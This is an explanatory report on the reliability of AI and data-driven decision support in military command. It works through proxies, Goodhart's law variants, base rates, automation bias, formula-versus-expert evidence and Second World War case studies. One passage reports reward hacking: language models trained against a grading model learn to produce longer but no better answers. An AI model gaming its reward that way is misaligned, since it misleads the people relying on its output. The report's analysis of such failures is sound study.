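# Reliability of Data-Driven Decision Support in Military Command

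## Terms and the path from battlefield report to command decision

A decision support system is software that organises data and offers analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now train many systems on data instead. An AI decision support system is one that uses machine learning, including language models, to produce its outputs.

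Commanders relied on figures long before they had software. They usually cannot observe what matters most, such as whether a district is safe or whether an enemy army is about to give up, so they measure something countable instead, called a proxy. Reliance on proxies is a weakness of both a chalked tally of destroyed tanks and a ranked list of targets on a screen. How far a commander can trust a tool depends largely on how good its proxies are and what people do with them.

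### What commanders and their staffs decide

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, a lieutenant or a battalion commander decides how to win the fight at hand, such as which road a patrol takes or whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. At the operational level, a general running a campaign chooses which battles to fight, in what order and with which supplies. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior officers set the war's aims and decide how many troops and how much money to commit. *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, an Army intelligence training text, treats the levels as a spectrum without precise boundaries, with the operational level linking the other two.

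Commanders of all but the smallest units work through a staff. Staff officers gather information, draw up alternative plans (called "courses of action"), test them in war games and present them to the commander, who picks one. After an attack, they estimate what it destroyed and what effect that had, which soldiers call battle damage assessment.

Much of this process is slow. American air planners issue an order for each 24 hours of flying, and the cycle from a commander's guidance to the first take-off takes 72 hours, because every target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft to carry it, a crew, and often tankers and an escort. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) add in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that one of them watched the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.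 Such frustration explains much of the demand for AI.

### What the software does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an AI decision support system by six functions.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one continuously updated knowledge base | Sensor reports, unit positions, weather, social media posts |
| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's job | For a logistics planner, the units likeliest to run short of ammunition |
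| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A duty officer rearranges a screen for one task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | Sends a fire order to an artillery unit once a person approves it |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, filtered where necessary | A summary that leaves out what the recipient may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Reads the status of guns from the artillery's own computers, with no retyping |

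The output of the "generate" function depends on the level of command. A tactical air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units that could intercept them. The head of a regional command gets a much vaguer output, which describes unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour and suggests ways to deter it.

### From an aim to a decision

A hypothetical case shows where errors can enter. A brigade holds a rural district under orders to leave it secure enough for the local government to run. This aim is already ambiguous, because the brigade may be thinking of its convoys while villagers worry about who comes to their doors at night. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), the American services' shared manual for judging progress, contains a useful test for this stage: if the staff cannot work out how to assess an outcome, subordinate units will probably struggle to pursue it.

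The staff then defines security as residents' ability to travel, trade and deal with officials without fear of violence. Fear is central to this definition, but nobody in the brigade knows how to measure it.

Next is the indicator, a specific piece of information from which the staff infers a condition. ALSSA says indicators should be relevant, collectable at reasonable cost, able to change quickly enough to register during the operation, and backed by resources. Attacks per month does well on cost and speed, since the brigade already logs attacks. But it may not be relevant, because insurgents who already control a village have little reason to attack anyone in it.

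A patrol might hear two shots from beyond a canal at dusk. Before filing a field report, the sergeant has to decide whether the shots came from an attack, a hunter or a wedding, and knows that calling them an attack means an hour of paperwork. Violence against villagers that no soldier witnesses may go unreported.

At battalion headquarters a clerk enters the report in a database. The form offers a menu, so "two shots, possibly hunters" becomes "small-arms fire", which omits the doubt. If the district boundary follows the canal, one wrong digit in the grid reference can put the incident in the neighbouring district. Real military data are often this unreliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe manual re-entry as slow and error-prone, and note that the Army's unit supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets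 and slides, and different commands have ended up with different versions.

The staff then includes the attack count in a combined score that gives half the weight to attacks and a quarter each to open market stalls and staffed police posts.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Attack component (100 − 2.5 × attacks), weight ½ | 50 | 75 |
| Market stalls open (%), weight ¼ | 60 | 60 |
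| Police posts staffed (%), weight ¼ | 70 | 40 |
| Combined score | 57.5 | 62.5 |

The score rose even though the police had abandoned almost half of their posts. Attacks fell because there were fewer policemen to attack, and in the weighted average this false improvement outweighed the loss of the posts. Readers could not tell from the final figure that the staff had chosen the weights in an afternoon's discussion.

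On the coloured map, a score of 60 or more is green and a score from 40 up to 60 is amber. A rise of five points therefore turns the district green, while a rise from 40 to 59 would have left it amber. Each unreported attack adds 1.25 points, so two unreported shootings could lift a district from 57.5 to green without any change on the ground. ALSSA notes that a written assessment takes far more thought than filling in a chart template, and that some leaders and analysts would use only written assessments.

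With a dozen districts to review, the commander spends a few minutes on the decision, sees that one district is rated green, and moves a company of soldiers to another rated amber. The decision would be wrong even if every entry in the database were accurate.

AI helps with only some of these steps. Automatic ingestion and direct interfaces can remove the clerk's typing errors, and good software could flag the empty police posts. But none of the six functions determines whether attacks are a fair proxy for security. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, all decision support systems rest on assumptions that give meaning to things a computer can define mathematically. People write those assumptions into rule-based software. A machine-learning system can form its own from training data, and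 these are harder for users to inspect. Errors also spread when every headquarters reads the same knowledge base. One miscoded incident reaches all of them, so their agreement is not evidence that the entry is correct.

### Doing the task and achieving the aim

Staffs divide indicators into measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether a task was done, so a brigade that planned 60 patrols and completed 60 scores perfectly. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task helped, and for that the staff has to watch the state of the district over time. The handbook of CIMIC-COE, NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation, makes much the same distinction, tying measures of performance to actions and measures of effectiveness to the state of the system that those actions should change.

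Performance is easier to report because the force controls it and knows the results the same day. Effectiveness is harder because staffs must work out what caused a change. Attacks may fall because patrols worked, because fighters went home for the harvest, or because the insurgents won. ALSSA tells staffs to be careful in attributing causes and to set out in advance a "theory of change", an explanation of why an action should produce its effect. When a headquarters reports patrols to a commander who asked about safety, often nobody notices that it has answered a different question.

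### Consistent, valid, reliable, calibrated

Consistency is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to represent, and a measure can be completely consistent without being valid at all.

In a hypothetical example, the government patrols district A daily and suffers 12 attacks a month. In district B, the two sides fight over every village, and there are 30 attacks a month. In district C, insurgents run the courts and collect the taxes, no soldiers go there, and there are no attacks. Two analysts count the attacks separately from the logs, a colleague recounts them a month later, and all three get the same numbers. They agree perfectly, but ranking the districts' security by these counts would make C, which the government has lost, the safest. More careful counting would only make people more confident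 in this wrong ranking.

Consistency still matters, because without it a change in an indicator might reflect only a change of observer. ALSSA therefore requires a definition tight enough for different observers to collect an indicator the same way. Consistency is easier to check than validity, which takes some independent knowledge of the truth.

Reliability is a broader term for how dependably a tool leads its users to correct judgements under the conditions in which they use it. It depends on the tool, the user and the setting together. Statisticians often use the word for consistency alone, which is too narrow for a commander's purposes. In a separate report on operational-level command, CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from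 predictions about people, for which accurate models do not exist. The same software might therefore be reliable for predicting where a shell will land but not whether a garrison will surrender.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. If the system is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 vehicles with that label will be enemy tanks. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, and an officer who trusts the number will authorise far more mistaken strikes than expected. Calibration alone is not enough. If 30% of all vehicles in a sector are hostile, software that gives every vehicle a 30% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but cannot help an officer tell which ones are.

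### Goodhart, Campbell and McNamara

The indicator described so far is weak even though no one is trying to manipulate it. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people or machines begin to base decisions on such an indicator. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper in 1976, in a collection based on a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In the invented district, the law applies once the brigade starts judging company commanders by their attack counts, and the commanders begin attributing more of the shots at dusk to hunters.

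Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had been making a related but broader argument since 1969. Campbell's law holds that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. His examples include the body count in Vietnam and American police departments under pressure to solve more crimes. Burglars there could earn lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, which distorted both the count of solved crimes and the sentencing. The equivalent for the brigade would be companies that stop patrolling dangerous villages because patrols draw fire. Reported attacks would then fall, and the reports would be accurate, but the villages would be worse off.

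The McNamara fallacy is treating what is easily counted as all that matters and ignoring the rest. It can occur even when nobody cheats or sets a target. The opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich named it after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, in a 1971 speech to marketing executives. Yankelovich described four successive steps: measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that the rest is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. In one much-repeated story from 1962, Air Force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara that his list of war metrics lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because Lansdale could not measure it.

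In war, this fallacy usually means neglecting the will to fight, the readiness of soldiers, units and governments to keep going, which equipment counts do not measure. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists morale, shock and popular support among the intangible factors that can overcome physical disadvantages and often decide an operation. It also quotes the historian Barbara Tuchman on opponents with "strengths and will that we never bothered to measure".

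### People and automated advice

A sound output can still lead to a bad decision, depending on how people respond to it. Automation bias means following automated advice that is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. The ICRC considers this danger greater when the output matches what the user expected. Consolidation adds to the danger because a complex system may take steps that several people once checked and merge them into a single proposal, which one officer must approve or refuse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has already shaped the choice by that point. An officer given a ranked list of targets, for example, is unlikely to consider targets left off it.

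Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct automated advice. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, so a high acceptance rate alone proves neither. An officer who approves 95 of 100 recommendations may be negligent or have a very good system.

### The systems and the evidence

A few systems recur in the evidence. American advisers in Vietnam used the Hamlet Evaluation System to rate government control of rural settlements. In the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, whose software could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. AI decision support systems in use include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System. Every American combatant command held Maven licences by early 2026. China is experimenting with its own systems.

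No single kind of evidence can establish how far to trust such tools, because each kind answers a different question.

- Theory: why can choosing the option with the best score lead to disappointment, even when the score is right on average?
- Archival history, from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War and from Vietnam: what did commanders believe at the time, and how did counting change what their units did?
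- Statistical re-analysis of the Hamlet Evaluation System: did the scores agree with each other, and did they track anything real?
- Audits and official reviews: how did claims of damage or progress compare with what inspectors later found?
- Forecast records: how often were people and models right when they had to commit themselves in advance, and did their confidence match?
- Experiments and accident reports: under what conditions do users follow bad advice or throw out good advice?
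- Tests of AI planning tools and language models: how does the software perform on problems that the testers control?
- Investigations of targeting systems in Gaza and Iran: what did staffs do with these tools under the pressure of a real war?

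## Theory: why a good score can point to a bad decision

A score can be right on average and still lead a commander to a bad decision. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, but that name covers several faults, and a remedy for one may not work for another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, choosing the options with high scores also favors those whose scores are too high by chance. In the extremal variant, pursuing a high score leads to conditions where the score no longer tracks the goal. In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between score and goal, and in the adversarial variant, someone with other aims breaks it.

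### Picking the highest score

Suppose software scores possible targets by military value. Each target has a true value V, which nobody can observe, and the score is V + E, where E is an error. Manheim and Garrabrant use essentially this model for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Let V and E be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors average out across all targets, but staffs pick from the top of the list.

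| Targets selected | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |

A target usually reaches the top because it is valuable and because error raised its score. Here value and error contribute equally, so about half of a high score is error, and the overstatement grows from 1.24 to 1.88 as selection tightens. Stricter selection still finds better targets, but it makes the staff's forecast less accurate. A headquarters that promises 3.77 will deliver about half of that.

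AI planning tools enlarge this effect because they generate more options to choose from. Under the same assumptions, the highest score among three courses of action overstates that plan's value by about 0.6 on average, and the highest among a thousand by about 2.3. The plan chosen from a thousand is still better on average, so generating more options is worthwhile if the commander discounts the winning score.

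*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to correct, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining prior expectations with new evidence. In the example, the correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some targets are harder to observe than others. Suppose target A scores 3.0 from one blurred image, with an error variance of 1, and target B scores 2.5 from several good sources, with an error variance of 0.25. The expected true values are 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B. An uncorrected list puts A first, and such lists tend to fill their top places with poorly observed targets.

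The correction also assumes that errors are normally distributed, so that huge ones almost never occur. Military databases contain cruder errors, such as a report attached to the wrong building. If 10 records out of 10,000 carry a mistake that adds ten points to the score, the top 100 targets still have a mean true value of about 1.7. But the top ten are almost certainly the ten faulty records, with a mean true value of about zero, no better than a random draw. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how common such extreme errors are. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. A later formalisation, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, which is doubtful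 in war because an enemy tries hardest to hide its most valuable sites.

### Rare targets and old records

A detector's hit rate can mislead an officer even before any sites are ranked. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites are military, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the civilian sites. It flags 90 military sites and 495 civilian ones, 585 in all. An officer who has heard that the detector "finds 90%" may think each flagged site is 90% likely to be military, when the chance is about 15%.

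The detector may be working as designed. If half of the 10,000 sites were military, it would flag 4,500 of them along with 250 civilian sites, and 95% of its flags would be correct. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of each kind will truthfully report that figure. For even 90% of flags to be correct where only one site in a hundred is military, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Requiring a second sensor with the same error rates to confirm each flag would reduce the flagged sites to 81 military and about 25 civilian, but only if the two sensors make mistakes independently. They may not, since a civilian depot full of green lorries could set off both.

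Outdated records cause a different error. Suppose that 1% of the places in a target database change use each year and nobody updates the entries. After seven years, about 6.8% of the entries (1 − 0.99⁷) are wrong. In a database of 5,000, that is about 340 places, perhaps including a barracks that is now a school. Better ranking software would still score the school as a barracks if it used the same old entry. A hundred strikes drawn from this list would hit about seven places that had changed use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) advises commanders to ask how often a system's data is updated. In this example, checking every entry once a year would keep the share of wrong entries to about 1% at most.

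### Outside the range of the data

In the extremal variant, the formula may have been a fair summary of all past observations. A hypothetical air wing learns from peacetime flying that each extra daily sortie requires two more hours of maintenance per aircraft. The rule holds at one or two sorties a day. Planning software that maximises sorties proposes four, but at that rate spare parts run out and exhausted mechanics start making mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship changes beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

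A change of place can have the same effect. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. If trained on Houston, it might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Testing in the new place would reveal that problem. The problem is harder to catch when an optimiser causes it, because the search itself leads away from familiar conditions. A staff that drafts three plans by hand will probably stay close to what has worked before, whereas software that compares thousands may settle on the one plan for which the formula is most badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply. Discounting high scores does not solve the problem when the old data contain no trace of the change. Planners can at least confine the search to conditions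 for which they have evidence, although they will then miss some good unconventional plans.

### Moving the indicator without moving the aim

The combined score for the invented district included the share of market stalls that were open, which was sensible because traders open when they feel safe. Suppose the brigade then starts paying traders to open. The share of open stalls rises from 60% to 90%, which adds 7.5 points to March's score of 57.5 and turns the district green, though nobody is any safer. The score is now misleading even though the records are accurate and no enemy has interfered.

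Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal variant and stress that it can occur without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the original relationship. In their example, a planner uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Extreme interventions can therefore achieve less than moderate ones.

The same fault can arise in training a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to score well with another model that grades their answers, gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so the grading model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. When a staff uses such a model to draft plans, a plan's length is not a reliable sign that it is thorough.

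### An enemy who knows the score

The causal variant can be an innocent mistake, but in war some people also gain when the measurement fails. Suppose the enemy adds 200 decoy launchers to the 10,000 sites, and the detector flags them as readily as real ones. The decoys add 180 false flags and cut the military share of all flags from 15% to 12%, which is a nuisance. They do far more damage if software ranks sites by their resemblance to a launcher. Real launchers sit under nets, so the enemy can build decoys that look more like launchers than the real ones do, and the first hundred strikes might all hit decoys.

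Insurgents can also choose when to fight. If they learn that the brigade moves its companies according to monthly attack counts, they can hold their fire for a month, wait for the soldiers to leave and then attack.

Partners with their own aims can also exploit a score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, someone who knows the official measure selects for the errors that suit them. A militia leader who knows that the software counts phone contact with suspects might get suspects to ring a rival. Rewards can lead to a cruder response, the cobra effect, named after a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A bounty on surrendered rifles would have the same weakness wherever rifles are cheap across the border. In Vietnam, units under similar pressure to produce numbers inflated their body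 counts.

Such tactics have drawbacks. Decoys take money and labour, holding fire gives the other side a quiet month, and an enemy has to know roughly what the software measures. Indicators that are secret or hard to fake should therefore stay reliable longer than public ones that are easy to fake, though probably not indefinitely.

### Rewards and unmeasured work

A reward can do damage even when nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. A military equivalent might be a targeting cell that both nominates new targets and rechecks old ones. A commander can count nominations, but careful rechecking is much harder to measure because most good checks change nothing.

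In the relevant version of the model, workers divide their effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and apart from any reward, they care only about the total effort, not how it is split. They enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work without a bonus. The whole job is worthless if they neglect the unmeasured task entirely. Even a small bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it more rewarding than an hour on the other, so workers who care only about reward and effort spend all their time on it. On a fixed wage, the same workers do less in total but are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is better under these conditions, even when workers do not mind risk.

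Suppose the value of the cell's work is the hours spent nominating multiplied by the hours spent checking. An analyst on fixed pay works eight hours, four on each task, for a value of 16. A bonus for nominations might lengthen the day to ten hours, all spent nominating, and the value would fall to zero. In an army, praise and promotion can take the place of the bonus.

One remedy is not to reward the count. Another is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A separate team that checks records and is not judged by its output would suit the stale-record problem well.

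Real analysts have professional pride and would seldom stop checking altogether. Doing one task may also make the other easier. Soldiers on foot patrol meet villagers whether or not anyone measures the meetings, so rewarding patrols could improve relations too. In the model, such a link between tasks strengthens the case for rewarding the measured one.

### Factors left out of the score

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made a broader case against judging war by numbers long before software existed. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) summarises his objections as being that numerical strength leaves out moral forces such as courage and the will to fight, that the enemy reacts, and that information in war is often wrong.

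Omitting a factor from a score leads to a wrong choice only if the factor affects the outcome and favors a different option from the one the score favors. Suppose a garrison's resistance equals its equipment points plus its morale points. Garrison A has 60 points for equipment and garrison B has 50, so a score based on equipment ranks B as the easier target. That ranking is right if both have 20 points for morale, or if A's better-equipped soldiers also have higher morale. But if morale is 20 in A and 40 in B, B will resist harder, by 90 points to 80, and attacking it first would be the wrong choice.

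How much equipment counts miss is an empirical question. Clausewitz called superior numbers the most common element in victory, and Gallitelli notes that Christopher Lawrence defends the use of force ratios with a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel, tried to include morale, leadership and surprise in an equation, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in it. A good record on past battles does not guarantee that a method will keep working. An enemy who learns that the other side counts only equipment has a reason to invest in whatever it does not count, so an omission that used to be harmless may become harmful.

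A score also leaves out what the possible outcomes are worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, define prediction as filling in missing information and judgement as deciding the payoffs. The system described earlier is 85% confident that a vehicle is an enemy tank. If it is well calibrated, and destroying a tank is a gain of 1 while destroying a civilian vehicle by mistake is a loss of 4, firing has an expected value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25. If the loss is 10, the expected value is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, and the officer should hold fire. The prediction is the same in both cases, and sensor data cannot determine whether the loss should be 4 or 10.

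In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and that both are often scarce in war. In an earlier paper, they sort military tasks by data quality and clarity of judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
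| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay based the table on reasoning rather than experiments, at a time when they could treat AI as statistical prediction. Language models now propose whole plans, so only tests can show where the machines' advantage ends. The argument about payoffs applies however good the software is, because somebody still has to take responsibility for the 4 or the 10, even when a model suggests the number.

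### Formulas against experts

Even so, decades of research in psychology count against trusting an experienced officer over a formula. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed the early comparisons of expert and formula predictions in 1954. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 suitable studies, on outcomes from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts did better in 8. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

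Even crude formulas can predict well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings, although that comparison included only 23 of the 111 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

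Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did. The exact weights matter little if each input counts in the right direction and all inputs are on a common scale. By that standard, the brigade staff made no serious mistake in choosing their weights in an afternoon.

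Their real mistake was using the number of attacks as an input. Dawes's result holds only if more of each input always means a better outcome, or always a worse one. Attacks are rare wherever either side is firmly in control, so a low count can mean control by either side, and no choice of weights can fix that. Someone who knows the district has to replace the count with a better variable, such as who collects the taxes.

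Formulas can also include intangible factors. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some of them highly impressionistic, and its predictions were clearly better than those of the psychiatric staff. Officers could rate a garrison's morale in the same way, but it would be hard to test whether their ratings predict anything because comparable battles are scarce. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 past cases per input before they improve on equal weights, so a formula with ten inputs could require 200 battles. The outcomes that Grove and Meehl list also do not include battles, which differ from medical diagnosis because an enemy may disguise its forces to mislead the formula.

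Experts should sometimes overrule even a good formula. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Overruling the formula is right because it is practically certain both that the leg is broken and that this will keep the professor from going. The same reasoning applies to a bridge that collapsed this morning on the recommended route, but not to a colonel's feeling that a garrison is wavering. Grove and Meehl point out that if experts' departures from the formula were usually right, experts would be more accurate than the formula overall, and they are not. They concede that a few justified exceptions may be lost among many careless ones, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise setting a high threshold for overruling.

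The formula should normally prevail over the general's intuition for spare parts, breakdowns or ammunition use, where there are thousands of records and the enemy has little chance to distort them. People still have to choose the aim and the inputs. For a first battle against an enemy with new weapons, Clausewitz's doubts are a good reason to distrust both a formula built on earlier wars and the general's intuition, which comes from the same wars.

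## Historical case studies: bombing in the Second World War and body counts in Vietnam

During the Second World War, British scientists used simple arithmetic in two campaigns. Counts of convoys and sinkings helped the navy protect its ships, but a calculation about bombed houses in Germany supported a forecast of German collapse that proved wrong. Some of the same scientists took part in both arguments, which makes the two cases especially useful to compare.

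### Convoys and depth charges

The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, thought large convoys were dangerous. It considered about 40 merchant ships ideal and did not permit more than 60. Its rule for escorts required three warships plus one for every ten merchant ships, though nobody seemed to know where the rule came from. Patrick Blackett, the physicist in charge of the navy's operational research (the scientific study of how forces carry out their tasks), saw that the rule was inconsistent with the Admiralty's belief, because it gave large convoys fewer escorts per ship. Three convoys of 20 ships would get five escorts each, or 15 in all, while a single convoy of 60 would get only nine. If the navy combined the three convoys, it could give the larger one all 15 escorts.

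Blackett's staff then went through two years of records. According to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, convoys of under 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. German submarines (U-boats) were therefore sinking roughly the same number of ships from a convoy whatever its size, about 0.8 from each small convoy and 0.6 from each large one.

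Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so the researchers spent several weeks looking for a mechanism, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They divided the danger into three parts. A U-boat was about as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. Its chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank about as many ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy offered more than enough targets. A convoy with four times as many ships at the same spacing covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter, so twice as many escorts can guard it equally well. After more weeks of argument, the navy changed its orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic.

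American analysts found the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter from a US Navy operations research report, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average sinkings per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest group ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest. Stronger escorts cannot explain the difference, since all three groups had about the same number of escorts. The analysts warned that there were too few losses to draw firm statistical conclusions, which is one reason Blackett's search for a mechanism mattered.

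Depth charges, the underwater bombs that aircraft dropped on U-boats, exploded far too deep to destroy U-boats at or near the surface, which were the easiest targets. Planners had set the charges to explode 100 or 150 feet down after working out how deep a U-boat could dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion. Researchers at RAF Coastal Command, the air force's maritime branch, pointed out that a U-boat with time to dive that far also had time to move, so the aircrew no longer knew where to aim. According to Walton's history of the research, the U-boat was still visible or had been under for less than 15 seconds in about 40% of attacks. A charge could destroy a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet.

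According to an account from Lancaster University, Coastal Command was setting its depth charges to 50 feet by the end of 1941, but inaccurate fuses meant that they might explode at about 65. By the summer of 1942 it had settled on 25 feet. In the second half of that year 7% of attacks sank a U-boat, up from the 2 or 3% that Walton gives for 1941. The rate reached about 40% in 1944. The shallower setting does not explain all of the increase, because crews also got better explosives and learned to aim better.

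The same researchers kept checking as the enemy adapted. In 1941 aircrews began to report U-boats vanishing from their radar screens. By autumn 1942 they had worked out, with help from intelligence, that the U-boats were carrying receivers to detect the radar. Leaving the radar on in daylight had become a disadvantage, which someone who looked only at its range would have missed.

Even at sea, sinkings were only a proxy for what Britain needed, which was cargo. Convoys are slow, and the American report estimates that ships in US coastal convoys carried only 69% of what they could have carried by sailing alone. Assuming monthly losses at sea of 4% in convoy and 20% outside it, convoys would take six or seven months to deliver more cargo in total. An admiral who considered only sinkings would therefore have chosen convoys even for a shorter war, in which they would have delivered less cargo.

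### Cherwell's arithmetic

In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared the claims of Bomber Command's crews with 633 photographs from the bombers' own cameras. Only about a third of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The air force's leaders disputed his statistics and commissioned their own study, which used the damage to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, argued that such a force could win the war in six months.

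On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombing. Portal added that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. Six weeks later Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short memo that seemed to show the policy would work.

Cherwell based his estimate on raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where a ton of bombs had on average demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected a new bomber to fly about 14 sorties in its lifetime and carry three tons on each, or roughly 40 tons in all. He also expected factories to build about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. He calculated that if half of their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million inhabitants would lose their homes, and he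 saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, objected that 7,000 bombers were more likely than 10,000 and that no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. These corrections change the estimate considerably.

| | Cherwell's assumptions | With Tizard's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried per bomber | 40 | 40 |
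| Share of bombs on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| People homeless, at 100–200 per ton | 20–40 million | 7–14 million |

Tizard (1942) concluded in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* that the bombing policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Blackett thought Cherwell had overestimated the likely results by 600%. Cherwell replied that he had done the sums for the prime minister's convenience, not as statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic anyway. Correcting the tonnage did not by itself refute him, since seven million homeless people would be a catastrophe for any country.

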